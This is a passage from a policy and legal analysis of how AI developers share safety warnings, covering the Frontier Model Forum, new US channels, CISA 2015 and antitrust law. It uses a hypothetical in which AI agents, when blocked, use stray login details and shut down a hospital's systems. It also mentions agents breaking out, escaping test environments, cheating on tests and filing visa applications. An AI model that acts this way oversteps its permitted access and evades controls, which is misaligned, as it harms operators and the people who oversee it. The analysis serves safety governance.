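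A sender learns very little from silence, because a recipient that does not reply may have tested its product and found nothing, or may never have opened the message. It is better to ask recipients to acknowledge the message and, later, to share the result of any test. Recipients may hesitate to admit in writing that their product has the same flaw, so a coordinator could collect the answers and publish only the totals.

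### The notice firm A could have sent

Suppose A confirmed the behaviour on March 10 and sent its first notice on March 12. The fields below combine those Johnson and colleagues list for security alerts with the details developers requested from Longpre and colleagues. The dates and figures are invented.

| Field | What A writes | What A leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Label | TLP:GREEN. "Community" means companies that build or run AI agents, including agent-makers' customers. | Nothing |
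| Permitted use | Testing, repairing and protecting systems, and warning customers. | Nothing |
| Summary | When something blocks our agents, they sometimes use login details that people have left in files the agents can read. | The tasks and the wording of the instructions, which could help someone provoke the behaviour on purpose |
| Affected systems | Our office agent, all versions since January, when it can read shared files. We have not tested other companies' agents. | Customers' names and the agent's internal design, which recipients do not need |
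| Frequency | 14 of 2,000 test runs in which we blocked the agent. | The raw logs, which contain login details and employees' names |
| Possible harm | None known so far. In a live system, the agent could change or delete records. | Speculation about particular victims |
| What to do | Remove login details from files. Limit each agent to the access its task needs. Make it stop and ask a person when blocked. Test it with dummy logins. | How our own safeguard works, because someone might look for a way around it |
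| Confidence | We are sure of the behaviour. We do not yet know the cause. | Guesses about the cause |
| Next steps | Fuller account by March 26. We have published nothing yet and will change the label to TLP:CLEAR on April 14. | Our release plans, which are commercially sensitive |
| Contact | A named engineer. Please acknowledge this notice, and tell us by April 9 whether you tested for the behaviour and how often you saw it. | Nothing |

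Without knowing the frequency, B could easily test too few runs. If B's agent behaves this way in 0.7% of blocked runs, as A's does, and B tries only 50 independent runs, there is a 70% chance that B will see nothing and conclude that its product is safe. B needs about 430 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

A can keep the exact test conditions below a tear line and share them on request with other developers' safety teams, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. A should also send the notice to the company that trained the underlying model, if that was not A. The public version matters because A may not know that B exists, and B may not belong to any group that receives green notices. Even if B first heard of the flaw on April 14, it would have had more than two weeks before May to test its agent and warn the hospital.

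### How a poor notice fails

A more cautious version of the same notice might read, "We have observed unexpected agent behaviour in some configurations and encourage vigilance." That is true and legally safe, but B's engineers would not know what to test. Johnson and colleagues describe a scenario in which thieves steal card details from a large retailer. The retailer tells its customers about the theft but does not reveal how the thieves did it, and within weeks they use the same methods on several other retailers. Vagueness can also be deliberate. Wei and Heim recount that when US rules on disclosing car defects were unclear, manufacturers answered the safety regulator's requests in misleading and confusing language.

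The opposite mistake is to attach everything. Suppose A sends its complete logs to several hundred recipients. The logs contain working logins, employees' names and the instructions that set off the behaviour, and A cannot know that every recipient will store them safely. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws is itself a target for attackers. Too much detail can also make the warning easy to miss. An engineer at B who opens 2,000 transcripts without a summary may put off reading them.

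Finally, A might send an excellent notice too late. If its engineers wait until they have found the cause, and that takes until June, the notice may be precise, safely edited and include a proven repair. Other companies could still use it, but B would receive it a month after its agent had shut down the hospital's scheduling system.

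## Who shares AI risk information today, and whether it is an industry custom

Premise 3 was that careful firms share risk information. Six of the largest AI developers have signed an agreement to exchange safety information, and the US government has started or proposed several more channels. This is limited evidence for the premise, because a company can join a forum and never send it a warning. Establishing a custom would require knowing which firms share which kinds of information, and how regularly.

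### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to build trusted channels for safety information among companies and governments. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share this information with one another. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). All six are parties to the agreement.

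Companies shared some risk information before the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement, which covers three categories of information, added a confidential channel for material that a company would not want to publish.

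| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples | Would firm A's discovery fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, tampering with training data | Probably, though all the examples involve someone attacking the model |
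| Threats | Attempts to manipulate frontier models or get into them without permission | Possible attackers, routes of attack, traces that attackers leave | No, because nobody attacked A |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | Perhaps, if A thought its agents could do harm on that scale |

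No category is specifically for incidents, though a company could describe the weakness behind an incident under the first one. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow to bring together the teams that work on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking, without burdening them with other issues. An agent that picks up stray passwords in an office is at best on the edge of that scope.

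Under the agreement, members may use the information they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models more safely (for example, by generating training data that corrects a known weakness), planning their response to incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards against known attacks, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and odd behaviour, and finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems.

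Under these rules, a member that heard from firm A could test and repair its own agent. But none of the nine purposes in the published list plainly covers warning a customer, so the member might be unsure whether it was allowed to tell the hospital. The full agreement may address this.

### The first year's results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, is the main account of what happened next. It reports that members shared the agreed kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May the Forum made a stronger claim, writing that sharing had led to "concrete safety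 and security improvements" at member firms.

Members may well have shared something useful, because a developer that receives a collection of jailbreaks can test its own model against them the same day. However, the account comes from an industry-supported body describing its own success. It includes no figures and no example of a fault that a member fixed because of another member's warning.

A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* says Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole told Congress that the copy can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards, so distillation is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

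Free riding should be less of a problem here than usual because all three companies stand to lose from the copying. Reporting an outsider's attack also causes a company little embarrassment, whereas Firm A would have to admit a fault in its own product. Evidence that rivals share information about outside attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they share information about faults in their own products.

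### What outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is not public. A commenter on an online discussion site noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that this makes it impossible to examine how anyone would enforce the agreement, if at all. The Forum says the agreement "enables" signatories to share. If it does only that, a member could comply without sharing anything.

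Even a published total would not show whether sharing is an industry custom. Suppose six members sent one another 150 warnings in a year. Sharing would look like a habit if each company sent about 25, but if one sent 140 and the other five sent two each, most members would mainly be receiving warnings. Readers would also need to know how many faults a company had found to tell whether 25 warnings covered nearly everything it knew or only a small selection.

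Events in the summer of 2026 were a partial test of the private channel, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both members. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face. That timing is consistent with Anthropic acting on the public news, but also with a private message sent on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI may not have known much earlier. The episode therefore does not show that the private channel failed, but there is little sign that it warned Anthropic before the announcement.

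Legal doubts may also limit what members share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information firms can share under competition and export-control law, and on when information a company volunteers to a government agency might become public. He asked for this 15 months after members signed the agreement, even though the Forum had built legal protections into it.

The Forum is also limited by its size. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Until that happens, a firm like B gets nothing through the channel, though a member may still choose to warn it separately.

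### What the US government has set up

In July 2026 the Trump administration created a coordination group, in effect a clearinghouse, for leading AI developers and the companies that run essential services. Participants are meant to tell one another about vulnerabilities they have discovered in their software and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them.

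This group could reach beyond the Forum's six members, and it includes the kind of organisation that a faulty agent might damage. But it was set up mainly for the flaws that AI models have become good at finding in ordinary software, such as a hospital's database. A tendency of the AI model itself is a different kind of flaw, so firm A could reasonably doubt whether to report one to this group.

The government had already planned a more permanent body. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, under the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security. It would spread warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure. Officials were still discussing it in February 2026, and it appears not to have opened since. (A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the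 federal project, and joining it is not the same as joining a government channel.)

The newest federal effort focuses more on reporting to the government than on sharing among firms. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within days it had its first case, the Anthropic test model that filed visa applications with the State Department. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government. The task force still told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

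The language was strong, but the task force did not issue a rule. It adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes the charter as starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Stan adds that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

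By November 12, Michael was describing progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force's members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further, reporting that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells AI software and is a weak source for such an important change.

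Companies have some reason to be wary of reporting candidly. The Federal Trade Commission can take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices, and its chairman helps lead the body that seeks their reports. Wei and Heim found few reporting systems that try to combine enforcement with collecting candid reports.

CISA, an agency that has long worked with operators of critical infrastructure, is missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence at the launch. Four weeks later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts thought the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. The agency did help write the voluntary guidance on AI incidents that came out the day after the task force's first meeting. But AI developers' warnings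 still need to reach operators such as hospitals to be useful, and CISA already has the contacts to deliver them.

### Promises and plans

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also made a promise to the president by signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Audits and controls help a company find its own problems, but they do not by themselves inform anyone else. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the commitment, while Nvidia and xAI signed it but are not Forum members.

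Two other channels are only plans. The Shared AI Findings Exchange was proposed in August 2026. The other, a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has stronger backing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the largest AI companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

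*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

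The comparison with FINRA somewhat overstates the power the AI authority would have. Most US brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. An AI authority without government backing could presumably expel a member that hid an incident, but the member could go on selling its models. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Still, of all these plans, this one could do the most to create a custom. If several leading developers publicly accepted a written standard on when to report, outsiders could compare a company's conduct with it.

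### What companies' own frameworks promise

AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will manage the gravest risks from their models. These frameworks often leave open whether the developer will share warnings, although a company that regularly shared them might be expected to commit to doing so. In its February 2025 framework, for example, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It said only that it "may also consider" informing other outside organisations, so it would be hard to argue that the company broke a commitment if it did not warn a rival.

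The most detailed comparison of such documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs its own decisions. Each of the 780 assessments includes a score, quotations that support it, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

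Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could clearly make much stronger promises. The gap between the best practices and the median company was widest in governance, which includes transparency, at 75% versus 20%.

These scores cover risk management as a whole, so a company that scored 34% does not necessarily share a third of what it knows. The standard is also demanding. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted it from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, building on an earlier framework by one of them. They caution that what a company does may differ from what it has written down. A developer might share less than its framework describes, or share a good deal through the Forum that its framework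 doesn't mention.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including a decision to pause development. They did not report how many promises to share information were hedged this way, so the proportion that is optional is unknown. But it would be surprising if companies that hedge on whether to stop building a dangerous model had firmly committed to telling competitors about it. Some commitments had also become weaker or vaguer over time without a clear justification. Companies also have a legal reason to word their commitments cautiously, since California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework.

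### How far a custom exists

The answer depends heavily on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | Who has some record of sharing it | How regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other weaknesses in models | The Forum's six members, in private; Anthropic has also published some | Repeatedly, by the Forum's account, but it gives no figures |
| Threat information, including attempts to copy models | The same six, in private; OpenAI has also published reports | Unknown, though the firms have a strong common interest |
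| Dangerous capabilities | The same six, in private | Unknown; the Forum reports exchanges without describing any |
| Incidents and near misses | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in public | Several times since July 2026, often late |
| Flaws in ordinary software found with AI | Participants in the White House group, mostly unnamed | Too new to judge |

The case for an industry custom is strongest for sharing jailbreaks and similar weaknesses. All six Forum members have agreed to a procedure for sharing them, and the Forum reports that they have used it. One could reasonably argue that this is a custom among the largest US developers. The main weakness in this argument is that outsiders cannot see whether all six take part or how much each holds back.

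Developers have a weaker record on disclosing incidents. The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some of that delay came from slow detection, not secrecy. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies whose systems the agents had breached, and government evaluators. If firms routinely disclosed incidents, the public would rely less on the other sources.

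Anthropic set a better example. It found most of its own incidents by searching for them, told the victims, and reported the visa applications to the government. But a few months of such conduct is weak evidence of a settled habit, especially when politicians were threatening the industry and journalists were looking for the next breakout. The companies may not keep it up if the pressure eases.

The custom also covers few firms. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time of the December 2025 evaluation, but the Forum has only six members, so at least half of those companies are outside its agreement. China's Moonshot AI, which had a breakout of its own in the summer of 2026, is also outside the agreement. Many other companies build products on someone else's model, as firm B may well do, and there is almost no evidence of how often they warn one another or whether they read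 the large developers' published warnings.

This matters for the hypothetical case because the hospital has to say whose custom firm A departed from. If A is a Forum member, the hospital can argue that A's peers share information about weaknesses in their models and that A did not disclose one. A would reply that its agents' habit was outside the agreement's narrow scope, that the agreement does not require anyone to share information, and that a warning through the Forum would not have reached B. If A is a small company outside the Forum, the hospital has no established practice to point to.

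Against B, the hospital needs to show a different custom, that companies pay attention to other companies' warnings. Anthropic's search in July 2026 is a good example, but it is only one, and Anthropic has far more engineers than most sellers of AI agents.

A lawsuit could fill some of the gaps. US courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents before a trial, generally even when the companies have agreed with each other to keep them confidential. The hospital's lawyers could ask for the Forum's records, which might show how many warnings each member had sent, how soon, and about what. Those records could establish a custom that is now only plausible, or they could equally show that most members had signed the agreement and then sent very little.

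## How US cybersecurity law protects voluntary sharing

When the US government first asked banks, power companies and telephone companies to warn one another about computer attacks in the late 1990s, they had legal doubts similar to those Meserole put to Congress. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats but does not require anyone to share it. The Act has lapsed twice since September 2025 and expires again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

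### The first sharing centres

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting systems the economy depends on, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive encouraged them to set up a centre to collect reports of attacks, analyse them, remove identifying details and pass the results to industry and government. It left the design to the companies but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model. Industries instead built separate centres, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

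The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and is among the most developed. It is a non-profit owned by its member institutions, which pay fees based on their size. A bank that detects an attack can report it through a secure portal, either anonymously or under its own name. The centre's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send it to members with a Traffic Light Protocol label. Health care has its own ISAC, which could pass on a warning it received to the hospital in the hypothetical case, even if firm A had never heard of the hospital.

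Companies that joined a centre still faced legal risks when they shared information. A company that described an attack might give a customer's lawyers evidence for a lawsuit, or be sued by someone whose messages it had passed on. Regular exchanges of information between rivals could raise antitrust suspicion. If a company reported an attack to a federal agency, a journalist or competitor could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency itself might fine the company over what it had disclosed. Showing outsiders a lawyer's analysis of the attack could also forfeit legal privilege, which lets a company withhold such advice from an opponent in a lawsuit.

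### What companies may share, and with whom

The central permission is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with any other company or the federal government, regardless of any other law, if the company is sharing for a cybersecurity purpose and protects classified information.

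A **cyber threat indicator** is information needed to describe or identify an item on a list in the U.S. Code. The list includes an attacker's scouting of a system, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping, and the harm an incident caused. A **defensive measure** is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks a malicious address. A **cybersecurity purpose** means protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability. An action that only violates consumer terms of service is not a cybersecurity threat.

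Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. If a thief got in through an employee's account, the account name may be directly related to the threat, but the names of patients in the same log are not. Privacy was one of the main worries about the Act in 2015. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven inspectors general, found no known harm to privacy or civil liberties from the Act in 2023 and 2024.

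Recipients of an indicator must also protect it from unauthorised access and obey any lawful restriction the sender puts on its use. This gives a label such as TLP:AMBER some legal backing, at least when the warning it marks qualifies as an indicator.

The Act also lets companies monitor their own systems for a cybersecurity purpose and bars lawsuits over monitoring that follows its rules. An AI developer that searched its transcripts for signs of a break-in would have a good argument that this provision covers the search. A search for signs that users were becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot would not get this protection, because its purpose would not be cybersecurity.

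### What each protection covers

The Act has a provision for each of the five fears, but each provision has gaps.

| Fear | What CISA 2015 provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act | A suit over the underlying accident can go ahead |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help against a threat | No protection for exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans |
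| Public-records requests | Governments must withhold indicators and defensive measures that companies share under the Act | Other material in the same report needs its own exemption |
| Loss of privilege | Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection | No matching promise when one company shares with another |
| Use by regulators | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action against them | It may inform rules on the security of information systems |

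A company that shares an indicator with the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it sends the indicator through the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and for a regulated company talking to its own regulator.

Under the U.S. Code, the president can designate a second channel at another agency, but not at the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency. A defence official is to build the Super Intelligence Force's planned early-warning system. If the Pentagon ran that system, the president could not make it a designated channel under CISA 2015, and a developer that sent it an indicator might need some other legal protection from lawsuits.

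The bar on lawsuits covers only suits over sharing or receiving information. If firm B sent other companies an indicator after the hospital shutdown, nobody could sue B for sending it, but the hospital could still sue B for selling a dangerous agent.

### No duty to share, warn or act

The Act also does not require companies to share. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), nothing in it "shall be construed" to create a duty to share an indicator or "a duty to warn or act based on the receipt" of one. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* adds that the Act does not make anyone liable for choosing not to take part.

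Under the clause, the hospital clearly cannot argue that firm A had to warn others because Congress authorised companies to share. It also cannot argue that CISA 2015 required B to act because a warning arrived through a channel the Act protects.

The clause less clearly protects A or B from an ordinary negligence claim, which would be based on state law. It restricts what courts may read into "this subchapter", meaning CISA 2015 itself. Congress could have written that no law creates a duty to warn, but it didn't. When it wanted to bar lawsuits altogether, it used much stronger words in the same section: "No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court". It also preserved defendants' existing defences under common law (law made by judges) without mentioning existing duties.

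B would reply that Congress wanted companies to receive warnings without fear of liability. If a warning can later be used to prove that the company receiving it was negligent, its lawyers may tell it not to subscribe. This is a serious policy argument, but the Act's text offers it little support. The Act overrides state laws that restrict or expressly regulate the activities it authorises, and a general duty to take reasonable care does not expressly regulate the sharing of indicators. B might also point out that the Act bars suits for the "receipt" of an indicator. The hospital would answer that it is suing over what B failed to do afterwards.

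Two related rules keep the system voluntary. Sharing an indicator does not entitle anyone to receive similar ones, and the Act does not permit federal agencies to demand information, make sharing it a condition of a contract, or give indicators only to companies that contribute their own. A federal AI clearinghouse therefore could not rely on CISA 2015 to impose the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, though a private body could still adopt one.

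### What happened in the automated exchange

Congress also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to build a channel that could accept indicators in real time. The agency CISA runs it as Automated Indicator Sharing, which is free to participants. Each participant connects a server to its security equipment, and the indicators then travel from machine to machine. The department's inspector general tracked the results in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

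| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of shared indicators swung even more because it depended on a few contributors. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022 over what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and accounted for 89% of that year's collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. The total could fall sharply again if that platform leaves.

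The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. It is hard to tell whether that is good value. An earlier audit, by DHS OIG (2022), found that the agency had added participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress on the quality of the information. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. The private participants the auditors interviewed called the exchange useful, but the auditors probably did not hear from companies that ignored it.

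The Act's official reviews are more favourable. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, concludes that the Act has "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It notes that companies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. The department may have set up the exchange anyway, because it was already working on it under earlier powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). GAO did not estimate how many attacks the sharing prevented.

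The figures for the exchange also leave out most other channels. The inspectors general list email, written reports, websites and meetings, as well as an automated feed for banks that the Treasury launched in May 2024. They found that sharing improved over 2023 and 2024, when the exchange had far fewer participants than in 2020. Some companies may have moved to channels they preferred.

Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a post on a law firm's blog, credits CISA 2015 with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the attackers, and investigators shared what they learned with 80 other countries. But the FBI official quoted in the post praised the companies for inviting his technical teams in to help, which they might have done without CISA 2015.

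### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress originally gave the Act ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explains that companies could still lawfully share threat information in those weeks, but at greater legal risk. Anything they had shared before a lapse remained protected.

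President Trump signed the second extension on February 3, and it ran to September 30, 2026. Wiley Connect describes it as retroactive to the original expiry date. That helped companies that had kept sharing during the gap, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. A spending bill then moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

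Nobody appears to have measured whether sharing fell during either lapse. The best available evidence is the impression of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he has not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He adds that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

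Daniel's members already had agreements and habits in place, so they are the companies least likely to stop sharing. The effect on newcomers matters more for AI, where most companies would be newcomers. Comparing sharing before and after October 2025 would also be difficult because the first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown. Daniel separately reports fewer alerts from the agency CISA, which he attributes to staff and budget cuts.

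In November 2026, a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to renew the Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). In their letter, they argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. They also cited AI as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

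The groups want a renewal to 2035 in the annual defence bill. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House lawmakers released a spending bill on December 8 that would extend the Act again and fund the government to March 19. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, is expected to lead Paul's committee in 2027, so the Act's longer-term prospects look better than its recent record suggests.

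If the Act lapsed again, A would not have the Act's protection from lawsuits for a warning it sent during the gap. Very little would change for A if it said nothing, because the no-duty clause would lapse together with the provisions from which someone might have tried to infer a duty.

### Which AI warnings qualify

CISA 2015 does not mention AI. The simplest cases are attacks in which AI is just one of the attacker's tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices. The attacker had login details stolen in past incidents, and the devices had weak passwords and no second login check. An AI company that saw this in its records could remove any unrelated personal data and then share the method, the accounts involved and the addresses of the attacker's machines, all of which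 would count as indicators.

In a more advanced attack, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's model into carrying out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign on its own, according to the security think tank CNAS (2026). Anthropic's description of the group's methods would also qualify, because the definition does not require a human to carry out the attack directly.

The answer becomes less certain when the problem is the AI system itself.

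| Information | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and addresses from a stolen-credential attack | Yes | They describe a threat to an information system |
| A flaw that an AI model finds in a web browser | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| Hidden text that tricks an AI agent into handing over private files | Almost certainly | It is a method of defeating a security control |
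| Firm A's discovery about stray login details | Probably | The behaviour can defeat a security control, though nobody is attacking |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful | The safeguard protects the public, not an information system |
| An attempt to copy a model by distillation | Doubtful | It may only break the terms of service, unless the copier also breaks in |
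| A model's ability to help design a pathogen | No | It is neither a threat to an information system nor a flaw in one |
| A model that cheats on its tests | Probably not | Cheating may not involve getting past any security control |

Firm A can reasonably argue that its agents' behaviour is a security vulnerability. The law treats any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control as one, and A's agents use other people's login details to get past a block. A notice that described this behaviour and told recipients to remove passwords left in their files would also cover the exposed password, which someone could argue is the real vulnerability.

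The definition of an indicator may cover only some information about misbehaviour in testing. A description of the software flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape their test environment is an indicator. A report that the models tended to pursue a high score by any available means is much harder to fit into the definition, although other developers might learn more from it.

Daniel thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would update them, for example to include distillation. The experts GAO consulted, however, saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times's summary of the GAO report. They also said that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

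Until Congress changes the definitions or passes one of the proposed safe harbors for AI reports, a careful sender can split its material into separate notices. The definition of an indicator covers only information *necessary* to describe the threat or vulnerability. Firm A could put the behaviour, the affected versions and the remedy in one notice. It could put its theory about how training produced the behaviour in another, because the theory might reveal trade secrets and might not qualify as an indicator.

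### What antitrust law allows for the rest

Ordinary antitrust law applies to information that falls outside CISA 2015, but it does not forbid rivals from exchanging safety information. The basic federal rule prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most information exchanges by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition.

In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical. An attacker's address, for example, does not reveal a company's future prices. The agencies drew on a 2000 letter in which the Department of Justice had said it would not challenge a similar exchange in the energy industry. That exchange excluded discussion of prices, purchasing and future product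 innovation. When CISA 2015 lapsed in 2025, Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) suggested that companies go back to the 2014 statement.

The same reasoning should apply to most warnings about AI failures. A warning that AI agents sometimes use stray passwords when they are blocked is technical, makes products safer and does not help anyone fix prices. The reasoning is harder to apply to warnings about dangerous capabilities. If a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can find flaws in banking software, the warning may be valuable, but it also reveals how good the next product will be. The energy companies had agreed to avoid certain subjects, including "future product innovation." The precautions that Belfield suggests for rivals, such as going through a government, would help here too.

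The companies' response matters as much as the information they share. If A warns B and each decides for itself how to respond, they have only exchanged information. But if they agree that neither will sell agents to hospitals until both have a repair, they have restricted what customers can buy. They might be able to justify the restriction on safety grounds, but the 2014 statement offers them little help.

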